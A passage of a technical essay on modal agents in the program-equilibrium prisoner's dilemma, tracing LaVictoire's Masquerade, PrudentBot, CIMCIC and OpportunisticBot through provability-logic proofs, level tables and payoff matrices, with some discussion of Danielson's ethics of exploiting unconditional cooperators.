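If the payoffs are complete and no other program reacts, defecting against CooperateBot earns more than cooperating with it. But Danielson's method was not designed to determine whether defecting is right. Elder explains that Danielson assumed selfish agents because they are the hardest case for anyone who wants to show that cooperation is rational, and that he did not claim people are selfish. This assumption strengthens his case for cooperating with conditional cooperators. But exploitation is easiest to defend when agents are assumed to be selfish, so the assumption gives little moral support to his treatment of unconditional cooperators.

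Elder objects to Danielson's whole project, arguing that when we call an act good, we don't mean that it will bring the agent the greatest benefit in the end. Elder also argues that if Danielson's programs differ from moral agents in important ways, Danielson has to explain what they can teach us about what people owe one another, and that if they don't, he has too thin a view of human beings. Barasz and colleagues, by contrast, write that their results have no direct implications for human beings, whose ability to read each other only slightly resembles an exchange of source code.

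They also note that if someone cared about viruses nearly as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. They add that such concern is far more relevant when dealing with people than with viruses.

When a player exploits CooperateBot, it gains 1 point and the other side loses 2. To calculate how much concern for the opponent would keep a player from doing this, suppose it values each of the opponent's points at w of its own.

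| Opponent's move | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperating is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 + 2w | 3 | w is above ½ |
| Defects | 3w | 1 + w | w is above ½ |

The threshold is the same in both rows, so someone who cares enough about every opponent to cooperate with CooperateBot would also cooperate with DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against DefectBot, so no single value of w above or below ½ explains its behaviour. To act as FairBot does out of concern for opponents, a player would have to care more about one that cooperates than about one that defects.

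People may well have preferences of that kind. Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, discusses Levine's argument that neither self-interest nor altruism explains how people behave in bargaining and public goods experiments. The subjects also seemed to respond to how altruistic they thought their opponents were. If that is why exploiting a harmless partner feels wrong, a programmer who shares the feeling should include it in the payoffs before deciding which program to submit.

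The programmer would also need to know who receives the opponent's points. The same few lines of code could describe a rock or a program submitted by a trusting person who will receive nothing, and a proof about how the code behaves cannot show which.

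## Masquerade: the 2012 attempt to exploit CooperateBot and still cooperate

In 2012, posting on LessWrong as orthonormal, Patrick LaVictoire tried to write a program that would exploit CooperateBot and still reach mutual cooperation with FairBot. LaVictoire, later one of PrudentBot's inventors, also wanted the program to defect against DefectBot, cooperate with copies of itself, and be unexploitable.

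He also ruled out special treatment for particular opponents. The program could not even recognise its own copies, because two programs can behave identically without either being able to prove it. Barasz and colleagues later called cooperation "robust" if it doesn't depend on the two source codes being exactly equal.

LaVictoire called his program Masquerade. It tries on simple strategies, which he called masks, and imitates the one that does best against its opponent.

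### Two constant masks

LaVictoire described an early version in an April 2012 post, *Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory*. The title refers to Yudkowsky's theory, under which self-interested agents can cooperate if they can predict each other's reasoning. The simplest program in the post has two masks, CooperateBot and DefectBot. It works out how its opponent would play against each, then makes the move of the mask that would score more.

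Against CooperateBot, the CooperateBot mask would get 2 points and the DefectBot mask 3, so the program defects. Against DefectBot, the masks would get 0 and 1, so it defects again. The program avoids the problem of logical counterfactuals because it never has to compute what would follow from a move it doesn't make. It uses only what the opponent does against some other, simpler program.

But two copies of this program defect against each other. Each copy defects against both CooperateBot and DefectBot, so when one copy tests the other, the CooperateBot mask gets 0 and the DefectBot mask gets 1, and the program defects.

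To fix this, LaVictoire added masks that respond to the opponent. A mask of this kind tries to deduce the opponent's move against it and has a fixed reply to each possible answer. With two moves there are four such rules:

- always cooperate (CooperateBot)
- always defect (DefectBot)
- make the same move as the opponent (FairBot)
- make the opposite move (the contrarian from the discussion of modal agents, which LaVictoire called AntiFairBot)

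He thought of each mask as a deal offered to the opponent, of the form "if I deduce that you're doing this, then I'll do that". The program looks for the deal that would earn it the most points. Against a copy of itself, the best deal is the FairBot mask, which gets 2 points from mutual cooperation.

### Why Masquerade checks its choice

LaVictoire used the name TrustingBot for a version of the program that simply makes the same move as its best mask. TrustingBot checks how the opponent treats the masks but not how it treats TrustingBot itself, so an opponent can exploit it by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against TrustingBot. TrustingBot calculates that the FairBot mask would get 2 points, cooperates, and gets 0. *Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory* notes that without a further check, other agents would exploit the program.

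The same thing can happen with an opponent that isn't trying to exploit anyone. LaVictoire's example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it predicts that the player will take that box alone. The predictor may be able to predict a simple program that always takes one box, but not a more complicated program that has decided to imitate it. In that case, the complicated program takes one box and finds it empty.

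Before it acts, Masquerade makes what LaVictoire called a sanity check. It searches for a proof that the opponent will treat Masquerade as it treats the chosen mask, and defects if it finds none. In the prisoner's dilemma, the check affects its move only when the chosen mask cooperates, since Masquerade otherwise defects either way. Like FairBot, Masquerade is unexploitable because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent does too.

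The check also seemed to explain how two copies would cooperate. Each would choose the FairBot mask and then look for a proof that the other cooperates. Since a proof of one copy's cooperation would lead to a proof of the other's, both would find such proofs by Löb's theorem and cooperate.

### The failure

In August 2012, LaVictoire announced an apparently fatal flaw in this argument. The Löbian circle starts only if both programs can prove that Masquerade will choose a cooperative mask, and FairBot cannot prove this.

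When Masquerade plays FairBot, it is easy to prove that the CooperateBot and FairBot masks each get 2 points. But Masquerade chooses the mask with the highest score, so FairBot also has to prove that no other mask gets 3 points by exploiting it. This is true, but PA cannot prove it even for the DefectBot mask, because proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot takes PA+1.

Giving FairBot a stronger proof system doesn't remove the difficulty. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 can prove that the old FairBot defects against DefectBot, but proving the same thing about the new FairBot takes PA+2.

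LaVictoire had hoped to avoid this by letting Masquerade use a weaker system to choose its mask and a stronger one for the masks and the final check. That version cooperated with FairBot but not with copies of itself. To choose the right mask against a copy, Masquerade has to prove that the copy cooperates with FairBot, and the weaker system couldn't prove this.

The contrarian mask made matters worse. We can use the level table to work out its match with FairBot:

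| Program | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | D | D |
| Contrarian | D | D | C |

Neither program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so by default FairBot defects and the contrarian cooperates. FairBot gets 3 and the contrarian gets 0. Both programs search only in PA, but proving the contrarian's move requires PA+2.

LaVictoire could drop the contrarian, since he knew of no realistic opponent against which it did better than both FairBot and DefectBot. He couldn't drop either of the other two, because Masquerade needs the DefectBot mask to exploit CooperateBot and the FairBot mask to cooperate with other copies of Masquerade. The match between those two masks alone was enough to cause the failure.

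### A FairBot that also looks for defection

LaVictoire soon fixed the problem by changing the FairBot mask. The new mask searches for proofs in PA, then PA+1, then PA+2 and so on, up to a fixed limit beyond PA+3. In each system, it first looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates, and cooperates if it finds one. Otherwise, it looks for a proof that the opponent defects, and defects if it finds one. If it reaches the limit without finding either proof, it defects. A later comment calls this program ToughButFairBot.

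The search for defection never changes ToughButFairBot's move. If a program provably defects, none of these systems can prove that it cooperates, so ToughButFairBot would have defected anyway. But the extra search does change how strong a system one needs to prove the move. A FairBot that looked only for cooperation would search every system up to the limit before it defected against DefectBot, and proving that all those searches fail takes a system beyond the limit. ToughButFairBot stops as soon as PA proves that DefectBot defects. To prove that ToughButFairBot defects, one only needs to show that its single earlier search, for a proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates, found nothing, and PA+1 can prove this.

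The order of the two searches matters. ToughButFairBot looks for cooperation first, so two copies of it cooperate by the usual Löbian circle in PA. LaVictoire had considered a FairBot that looks for both kinds of proof at once and acts on whichever it finds first, but two copies of that bot might find a proof of mutual defection before one of mutual cooperation.

The repaired Masquerade uses only DefectBot and ToughButFairBot as masks. It works as follows:

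1. For each mask, search PA, then PA+1 and so on, for a proof of both moves in a match between the mask and the opponent. Stop at the first result proved.
2. Choose the mask with the higher score. If neither gets more than 1 point, defect.
3. Otherwise, search the same systems for a proof that the opponent makes the same move against Masquerade as it made against the chosen mask. If there is one, make the mask's move. If not, defect.

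| Opponent | DefectBot mask gets | ToughButFairBot mask gets | Masquerade's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | (D,D) |
| CooperateBot | 3 | 2 | (D,C) |
| ToughButFairBot | 1 | 2 | (C,C) |
| A copy of Masquerade | 1 | 2 | (C,C) |

A reader asked whether adding CooperateBot as a third mask would spoil the last result. LaVictoire replied that it wouldn't, because Masquerade defects against CooperateBot, so that mask would get 0 against a copy of Masquerade. He had left CooperateBot out only to avoid proving several more easy lemmas.

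### From PA to PA+4

The last two rows of the table depend on a chain of lemmas, each about how strong a system must be to prove what the programs do.

| Statement | Provable in |
|---|---|
| DefectBot defects against every opponent | PA |
| Two ToughButFairBots cooperate | PA |
| ToughButFairBot defects against DefectBot | PA+1 |
| Masquerade's search returns (D,D) for two DefectBots | PA+1 |
| Masquerade's search returns (D,D) for ToughButFairBot and DefectBot | PA+2 |
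| Masquerade's search returns (C,C) for two ToughButFairBots | PA |
| Masquerade defects against DefectBot | PA+3 |
| Masquerade and ToughButFairBot cooperate | PA+3 |
| Two Masquerades cooperate | PA+4 |

Proving what the search returns can take a stronger system than proving how the match ends. For example, PA proves that two DefectBots defect. But the search returns the first result it proves, and it tries (C,C) before (D,D). To prove that it returns (D,D), one must rule out that it first found a proof of (C,C) or another wrong result, which requires the consistency of PA. For two ToughButFairBots, PA is enough because (C,C) is both the correct result and the first one tried.

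When Masquerade plays DefectBot, each mask gets 1 point, so Masquerade defects without making the check. PA+3 can prove this because it can prove what both searches return.

Against ToughButFairBot, the DefectBot mask gets 1 and the ToughButFairBot mask gets 2. Masquerade therefore goes on to the check and cooperates if it finds a proof that ToughButFairBot cooperates. ToughButFairBot is looking for a proof that Masquerade cooperates, which seems to create a Löbian circle in PA+3. But a reader noticed that ToughButFairBot searches PA, PA+1 and PA+2 before it reaches PA+3, and would stop and defect if one of those systems proved that Masquerade defects. It was unclear how PA+3 could rule this out.

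Benja Fallenstein, another of PrudentBot's later inventors, supplied the missing step. Working in PA+3, suppose that PA+3 proves Masquerade's cooperation but ToughButFairBot defects anyway. Then:

1. ToughButFairBot must have stopped early, so PA+2 proves that Masquerade defects.
2. PA+3 includes the assumption that PA+2 is consistent, and from this it follows that Masquerade does defect.
3. Masquerade would have cooperated if PA+3 proved that ToughButFairBot cooperates. So PA+3 does not prove this, and since an inconsistent system proves everything, PA+3 must be consistent.
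4. But PA+3 proves everything that PA+2 proves, so it proves both that Masquerade cooperates and that it defects. It is therefore inconsistent, which contradicts line 3.

So if PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates, ToughButFairBot cooperates too. This closes the circle, and both programs cooperate.

The match between two Masquerades uses the results one step further down the table. Each copy tests the other against the two masks and finds that the DefectBot mask gets 1 and the ToughButFairBot mask gets 2. Because PA+4 assumes that PA+3 is consistent, it can prove that both copies reach the check with the ToughButFairBot mask. There, each cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate.

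### What Masquerade still missed

Masquerade can fail to exploit an opponent that it could safely exploit. LaVictoire's example was StupidBot, which cooperates with a program exactly when PA+4 proves that the program cooperates with ToughButFairBot. StupidBot defects against the DefectBot mask and cooperates with the ToughButFairBot mask, so Masquerade chooses to cooperate. The check succeeds, and both programs get 2. But StupidBot's move depends only on how Masquerade plays against ToughButFairBot. If Masquerade had an extra rule to defect against StupidBot alone, StupidBot would still cooperate, and Masquerade would get 3. Masquerade misses this because its masks show how an opponent responds to a different program, which is not always how the opponent would respond to a different move by Masquerade.

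LaVictoire also found that several readers wanted something simpler. One of them proposed OpportunisticBot, which looks for unconditional cooperation without using any masks.

More seriously, Masquerade doesn't cooperate with the original FairBot, as LaVictoire acknowledged in 2013 when announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues. The original FairBot searches for proofs only in PA, and Masquerade's choice of mask depends on facts that PA cannot prove. In the level table, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, so at level 1 Masquerade's search finds that the DefectBot mask gets 3 points against FairBot, and Masquerade defects. PA therefore cannot prove that Masquerade cooperates, so FairBot defects. Masquerade's check fails, and both get 1 point, whereas two FairBots would each get 2.

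That lost point cancels the point gained from one CooperateBot, so Masquerade does better than FairBot only where CooperateBots outnumber FairBots, counting just those two opponents.

According to LaVictoire, the group found nothing better until Barasz and Herreshoff had written their program for computing matches between modal agents. They then found PrudentBot, which keeps Masquerade's test of how the opponent plays against DefectBot. It uses PA+1 for that test because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot doesn't compare the scores of different masks. It searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it in PA, the system that the original FairBot uses.

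## PrudentBot: testing the opponent against DefectBot

PrudentBot was one result of a workshop that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held in Berkeley in April 2013. The group no longer had to prove a chain of lemmas for every candidate because they had Barasz and Herreshoff's program. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell describe the program in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) as efficient enough to run tournaments between dozens of modal agents. The program uses the same mathematics as the level table.

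PrudentBot keeps FairBot's condition for cooperating and adds a second one.

### The two conditions

In pseudocode, PrudentBot does the following when it plays an opponent X:

```
if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot
and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

If we write PB for PrudentBot, DB for DefectBot and ∧ for "and", the formula is

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

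The second box describes a proof in PA+1, although □ refers to proofs in PA. PA+1 adds the axiom that PA is consistent. If we treat that axiom as an assumption, a proof in PA+1 that X defects against DefectBot becomes a proof in PA that, if PA is consistent, X defects against DefectBot. The conversion also works in reverse, so the formula and the pseudocode agree.

Arbital puts both conditions inside a single box, which makes no difference because PA proves two statements together exactly when it proves each of them. But Arbital leaves out the brackets around the conditional. Without them, the formula would usually be read as "if X cooperates with PrudentBot and PA is consistent, then X defects against DefectBot". That is trivially true of DefectBot, so a program with this formula would cooperate with DefectBot and get 0.

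The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason as FairBot. The second condition preserves this because it can only turn cooperation into defection. The same is true of any test added to FairBot's condition, so a badly chosen test can lose points only by preventing cooperation.

The second condition tests whether the opponent ever withholds cooperation. CooperateBot never does. FairBot withholds it from any program whose cooperation it can't prove, and DefectBot is the simplest such program. DefectBot is also a natural choice because every unexploitable program must defect against it. An unexploitable opponent can therefore fail the test only if PA+1 is too weak to prove that the opponent defects.

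### Four matches

When PrudentBot plays DefectBot, its first condition requires a proof that DefectBot cooperates, so the condition is equivalent to □⊥. The second condition holds at every level, because PA proves that DefectBot defects against a copy of itself. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □⊥ holds, just as FairBot does. It cooperates at level 0 and defects from level 1 up, and PA+1 proves that it defects.

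Against CooperateBot, the first condition holds at every level. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so "CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to ⊥, and the second condition becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥). The formula in brackets is equivalent to □⊥, which means that PA is inconsistent, so the second condition simplifies to □□⊥. This holds at levels 0 and 1 but fails from level 2 up, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3 points.

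We can reach the same result without levels. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 does too. PA+1 could also prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot only if PA+1 were inconsistent. PA+2 has an axiom that rules out this inconsistency, so it proves that the second search fails and that PrudentBot defects. PA+1 can't prove that the search fails, because it would have to prove its own consistency.

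**FairBot.** The argument has five steps:

1. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □⊥ holds, so PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot.
2. PA can check that proof, so PA proves that PrudentBot's second condition holds.
3. PA therefore proves that PrudentBot cooperates if FairBot's cooperation is provable.
4. By FairBot's definition, PA proves that FairBot cooperates if PrudentBot's cooperation is provable.
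5. Lines 3 and 4 form a Löbian circle, so PA proves that both cooperate.

In the formula, the second condition becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥). The part in brackets is true at every level, and so is the box.

When PrudentBot plays a copy of itself, the second condition again holds at every level, because PrudentBot's move against DefectBot is also □⊥, as we saw above. So PrudentBot cooperates with its copy exactly when PA proves that it does. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it, and both copies cooperate.

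| PrudentBot's opponent | First condition | Second condition | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up | Result | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | □⊥ | always holds | C | D | D | (D,D) | 1 |
| CooperateBot | always holds | □□⊥ | C | C | D | (D,C) | 3 |
| FairBot | always holds | always holds | C | C | C | (C,C) | 2 |
| A copy of itself | always holds | always holds | C | C | C | (C,C) | 2 |

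Line 2 of the argument about FairBot explains why PrudentBot succeeds where Masquerade failed. PA only has to prove that PA+1 contains a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, not that FairBot actually defects, and one can check a proof without accepting its axioms. Masquerade's choice of mask depended on its search not finding certain proofs, which PA can't establish. PrudentBot cooperates when two proofs exist, and PA can confirm that a proof exists when one does. PA alone therefore proves that two PrudentBots cooperate, while the argument for two Masquerades needed PA+4.

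PrudentBot's defections are harder to prove than its cooperation because it defects only when a proof search fails. Every boxed statement is true at level 0, so PrudentBot cooperates with every opponent at that level. PA therefore never proves that PrudentBot defects against anyone, but FairBot doesn't need such a proof.

### The results together

The table gives the result of every match between the four programs and the payoff to the program named at the start of the row.

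| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | (C,C), 2 | (C,D), 0 | (C,C), 2 | (C,D), 0 |
| DefectBot | (D,C), 3 | (D,D), 1 | (D,D), 1 | (D,D), 1 |
| FairBot | (C,C), 2 | (D,D), 1 | (C,C), 2 | (C,C), 2 |
| PrudentBot | (D,C), 3 | (D,D), 1 | (C,C), 2 | (C,C), 2 |

PrudentBot gets 1 point more than FairBot against CooperateBot and the same payoff against the other three opponents. No program in the table does better than PrudentBot in any column. PrudentBot matches DefectBot's score against CooperateBot, and it also gets 2 points against both FairBot and PrudentBot, which DefectBot does not.

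Arbital writes that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot. This is true of the four programs in the table, but some other opponents cooperate with FairBot and not with PrudentBot. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot* gave the example of a program that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. FairBot gets 2 points against this program. PrudentBot gets only 1, because it defects when PA+1 can't prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and PA+1 can't prove this about the commenter's program.

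Two PrudentBots also form a program equilibrium in Tennenholtz's sense, because a program could get more than 2 points against PrudentBot only by exploiting it, which no program can do. The same is true of FairBot, so a FairBot and a PrudentBot form an equilibrium too. A programmer who expects to meet FairBot loses nothing by submitting CooperateBot, which gets the maximum 2 points against FairBot but 0 against PrudentBot.

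Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that PrudentBot also cooperates with a program called CIMCIC, which Critch, Dennis and Russell had introduced. The name stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". If P is CIMCIC's cooperation and Q the opponent's, the formula is

P ↔ □(P → Q).

Oesterheld's proof that PrudentBot and CIMCIC cooperate follows the one for FairBot. PA+1 proves that CIMCIC defects against DefectBot, and PA proves that this proof exists. The rest of the argument uses Löb's theorem to resolve the circularity of each program's cooperation depending on the other's.

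The argument is shorter when there is no limit on the length of proofs, because CIMCIC is then another version of FairBot. Every P on the right-hand side is inside the box, so we can substitute □Q for P, as we did with Payor's condition, and get □Q ↔ □(□Q → Q). If PA proves Q, it also proves □Q → Q, and the other direction is Löb's theorem. Since PA proves that FairBot and CIMCIC always make the same moves, PrudentBot, as a modal agent, has to treat them alike.

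### Why the second proof needs PA+1

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA proves a contradiction (□⊥), so the statement that FairBot defects against DefectBot is equivalent to ¬□⊥. This says that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. As Oesterheld explains, if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so FairBot, PrudentBot and CIMCIC would each find the proofs they search for and cooperate with every opponent. Proving that any of these programs ever defects therefore requires assuming that PA is consistent.

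We believe that PA is consistent, but the program's own test ignores level 0 only if that assumption is inside the box. Our belief lets us ignore level 0 only when we read off a program's actual move. A boxed statement at level 5 still depends on all the levels below it, including level 0.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposes its own PrudentBot and runs into this problem. The proof that this bot cooperates with FairBot has to assume consistency inside the match that the program imagines, because assuming it for the real match isn't enough. The paper calls the problem seemingly "fatal" for the proposal and says it gives some intuition for why the original PrudentBot uses PA+1.

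To see what goes wrong, we can work out a variant V that uses PA for both proofs:

V(X) ↔ □X(V) ∧ □¬X(DB).

Against CooperateBot, the first condition always holds and the second is □⊥. V therefore cooperates at level 0 and defects from level 1 up, so it gets 3 points. PA+1 can prove this result, while the same result for PrudentBot needs a stronger system.

Against FairBot, the second condition is □¬□⊥, "PA proves that PA is consistent", which holds only at level 0, so V defects from level 1 up. FairBot still cooperates at level 1, because V cooperates at level 0. From level 2 up, FairBot finds no proof that V cooperates, so it also defects and each gets 1 point.

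Two copies of V also defect against each other from level 1 up, because V's move against DefectBot is □⊥, which makes each copy's second condition □¬□⊥ again.

| V's opponent | V at levels 0, 1, 2 | Opponent at levels 0, 1, 2 | Result | V's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, D, D | C, C, C | (D,C) | 3 |
| DefectBot | C, D, D | D, D, D | (D,D) | 1 |
| FairBot | C, D, D | C, C, D | (D,D) | 1 |
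| A copy of V | C, D, D | C, D, D | (D,D) | 1 |

V makes the same moves in every row, and would do so against any other modal agent. At level 0, each modal agent makes the same move against every opponent, since every box is true there. V cooperates at a level above 0 only if its opponent, at level 0, cooperates with V and defects against DefectBot. No modal agent can do both, so V defects against all of them and gets the same payoffs as DefectBot would against CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot.

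PA+1 removes the conflict because level 0 doesn't matter for its proofs. FairBot must cooperate with everyone at level 0 for the Löbian circle to work, but it can still pass PrudentBot's test by defecting against DefectBot from level 1 up.

Using PA+1 for both proofs isn't enough either. Against DefectBot, the first condition then requires PA+1 to prove a contradiction, which is □□⊥. The program therefore cooperates with DefectBot at levels 0 and 1, and proving that it defects requires PA+2. When two copies meet, each looks for a proof in PA+1 that the other defects against DefectBot, finds none and defects. They still cooperate with FairBot, since PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. LaVictoire and colleagues give the general rule that the test against DefectBot must use a stronger system than the first condition, or PrudentBot will not cooperate with itself.

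### Absence of proof is not enough

A simpler-looking program would keep the first condition but replace the second with ¬□X(DB), which requires only that PA not prove that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. One commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* remembered PrudentBot's test in roughly this form, as a requirement that the opponent could defect against DefectBot.

This condition is easier to satisfy than PrudentBot's. If PA+1 proves that an opponent defects against DefectBot, the opponent does defect, so PA cannot prove that it cooperates. CooperateBot still fails the test. We might therefore expect the new program to reach mutual cooperation with every opponent that PrudentBot does, and perhaps with others.

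In fact, it loses both FairBot and its own copies. At level 0, PA proves everything, including that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the new program defects there:

| Program | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new program against FairBot | D | D | D |
| FairBot against the new program | C | D | D |

FairBot cooperates with the program only if it finds a proof in PA that the program cooperates. For such a proof to exist, PA would have to prove that a search for a proof finds nothing, which it can never do. Two copies of the program fail to cooperate with each other for the same reason, since each defects at level 0 and so neither can prove that the other cooperates.

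Requiring PA to prove that the search finds no proof is no better, because the condition would be □¬□X(DB), which fails at every level above 0 for every opponent.

PrudentBot's second test therefore has to be a proof search that succeeds when the opponent is acceptable. An opponent checking whether PrudentBot will cooperate can then use the proof that PrudentBot will find.

### PrudentBots with different proof systems

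PA+1 is the weakest system in the series that works for the second test, but a programmer could choose a stronger one. Two PrudentBots still cooperate with each other if one uses PA+1 for the second test and the other uses PA+100, while both use PA for the first.

DefectBot passes the second test in either version, so each program still cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □⊥ holds. PA+1 therefore proves that each program defects against DefectBot, and so does PA+100, since it proves everything that PA+1 proves.

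So each program passes the other's test, and PA can confirm this by checking the proofs. Each then cooperates if PA proves that the other does, and by the Löbian circle both cooperate. The same argument works for any two systems from PA+1 up. LaVictoire and colleagues note that a much stronger system makes more opponents acceptable without making PrudentBot less safe.

Changing the system for the first condition is riskier. If a PrudentBot uses PA+m for that condition, its move against DefectBot is m + 1 boxes followed by ⊥. The bot cooperates at levels 0 to m and defects above that, so the weakest system that can prove its defection is PA+(m+1). Another PrudentBot will cooperate with it only if the other bot's second test uses a system at least that strong.

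| First PrudentBot uses | Second PrudentBot uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PA and PA+1 | PA and PA+100 | (C,C) |
| PA and PA+100 | PA+99 and PA+1000 | (C,C) |
| PA and PA+1 | PA+1 and PA+2 | (D,D) |

The two programs in the last row each cooperate with their own copies. But proving that the second defects against DefectBot requires PA+2, and the first searches for that proof only in PA+1. The first therefore defects against the second, and the second can't find a proof that the first cooperates.

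FairBots that use different systems don't have this problem. PrudentBot's extra test makes its cooperation depend on how strong the two programmers' systems are, although the systems needn't be the same. Two programmers who both use PA for the first condition avoid the problem, whatever system they each use for the second.

### A test of something else

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot would cooperate anyway. Ideally, PrudentBot would decide whether to defect based on how its opponent would respond if PrudentBot defected. Instead, it tests how the opponent plays against DefectBot.

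A commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* called the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked" for this reason. *Yet More Modal Combat* proposes an alternative program that refers only to the situation it is actually in, and presents this as a key advantage. Whether a third program can be avoided is a separate question.

The two questions are closely related for a rank-0 opponent, whose move depends only on what is provable about the other player's move against it. If PA could prove that PrudentBot defects against such an opponent, the opponent would make the same move against PrudentBot as it does against DefectBot. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot, and it would also defect against PrudentBot if PrudentBot provably defected against it.

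But PA never proves that PrudentBot defects, even when PrudentBot does defect. This matters against the reversed FairBot, which defects if PA proves that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise. The reversed FairBot defects against DefectBot at every level, so it passes PrudentBot's second test.

| Program | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | C | D | D |
| Reversed FairBot | D | C | C |

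PrudentBot finds no proof in PA that the reversed FairBot cooperates, so it defects. The reversed FairBot finds no proof that PrudentBot defects, so it cooperates, and PrudentBot gets 3 points. The test against DefectBot correctly shows that the reversed FairBot sometimes defects, but wrongly suggests that it will defect when PrudentBot does. PrudentBot gets the extra point only because its first condition fails, and FairBot would get it too.

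Against opponents of higher rank, PrudentBot can score one point less than it safely could. For example, suppose a program cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. DefectBot doesn't cooperate with FairBot, so this program defects against DefectBot, and PA+1 can prove that it does. PrudentBot does cooperate with FairBot, so the program cooperates with PrudentBot. Both of PrudentBot's conditions hold, so it cooperates too, and each program gets 2 points. PrudentBot could have gotten 3 by defecting.

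Yet the opponent would cooperate even if PrudentBot defected against it, as long as PrudentBot kept cooperating with FairBot. A version of PrudentBot with a special rule to defect against this opponent would get 3. Masquerade missed a point against StupidBot in the same way. Unlike PrudentBot, DefectBot defects against everyone, so an opponent may defect against it because of what it does in some other match.

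## Programs that look for unconditional cooperation without using DefectBot

PrudentBot chooses its move against an opponent by checking how that opponent plays against DefectBot. *Yet More Modal Combat* objects that if the players were physical computers, PrudentBot would have to consider a world in which someone had replaced its code with DefectBot's. An opponent in that world might notice the replacement and decide that investigating it is far more important than the game. A commenter replied that nothing like this happens in the formal model, where the test only concerns what the opponent's code does in a different match.

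That reply doesn't explain why the different match should be against DefectBot. In the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, one participant suggested requiring only that the opponent doesn't cooperate with every program. But an opponent that defects against one specific program and cooperates with all others would pass this test, even though PrudentBot could safely exploit it. The test would also need a formula about all programs at once, which a modal agent cannot have. Barasz and colleagues list the study of agents with such formulas among their open problems.

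They also find it "a bit clunky" for modal agents to refer to other programs. An agent of rank 0 makes no such references, but they prove that no rank 0 agent can replace PrudentBot.

### Why rank 0 is not enough

Theorem 4.10 of their paper states that if PA proves that a rank-0 modal agent X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. Let φ be X's formula, so X cooperates with an opponent Z exactly when φ(Z(X)) holds. Let ⊤ be a statement that is always true.

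1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so X(CB) is equivalent to φ(⊤).
2. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that X does, so X(FB) is equivalent to φ(□X(FB)).
3. PA proves X(FB) by assumption. PA can check that proof, so it also proves □X(FB), which makes □X(FB) provably equivalent to ⊤.
4. The right-hand sides of lines 1 and 2 are therefore equivalent, and PA proves that X makes the same move against both opponents.
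5. Since PA proves X(FB), it proves X(CB).

FairBot cooperates with X only when it has a proof that X cooperates, so the assumption holds whenever the two reach mutual cooperation. FairBot therefore defects against any rank-0 agent that exploits CooperateBot. PrudentBot avoids this because its formula also depends on the opponent's move against DefectBot, which is different for FairBot and CooperateBot.

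The same proof works if we replace FairBot with any opponent, including a copy of X, as long as PA proves that both sides cooperate. A rank-0 agent that exploits CooperateBot can still cooperate with its copies, but only if PA cannot prove that it does.

An agent's formula might also refer to the agent's own move. Barasz and colleagues show that these references don't raise the agent's rank if they are inside boxes, because one can always rewrite the formula without them. Searches in PA+1 don't raise the rank either, since we can write them as boxes with an added assumption. The theorem therefore covers most of the programs proposed as replacements for PrudentBot.

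### OpportunisticBot

Wei Dai proposed OpportunisticBot in 2012, in reply to LaVictoire's repaired Masquerade. It searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates, first with a weak method and then with a strong one. It defects if the weak search succeeds, cooperates if only the strong search succeeds, and defects if both fail. This relies on unconditional cooperation being easier to prove than conditional cooperation.

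*Yet More Modal Combat* describes the same design with any suitable pair of proof systems, such as PA and PA+1. If P is the program's cooperation and Q the opponent's, the formula for that pair is

P ↔ ¬□Q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → Q).

The program is unexploitable because it cooperates only when PA+1 proves that the opponent cooperates. At level 0 every search succeeds, including the weak one, so the program defects against every opponent at that level.

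| OpportunisticBot's opponent | OpportunisticBot at levels 0, 1, 2 and up | Opponent at levels 0, 1, 2 and up | Result | OpportunisticBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, D, D | C, C, C | (D,C) | 3 |
| DefectBot | D, C, D | D, D, D | (D,D) | 1 |
| FairBot | D, D, D | C, D, D | (D,D) | 1 |
| A copy of itself | D, C, C | D, C, C | (C,C) | 2 |

Two copies cooperate from level 1 up, so PA+1 can prove that they cooperate, but PA cannot, as the theorem requires. FairBot needs a proof in PA and never finds one. A commenter on the post noticed this and explained that FairBot cannot prove that the other program's weak search fails.

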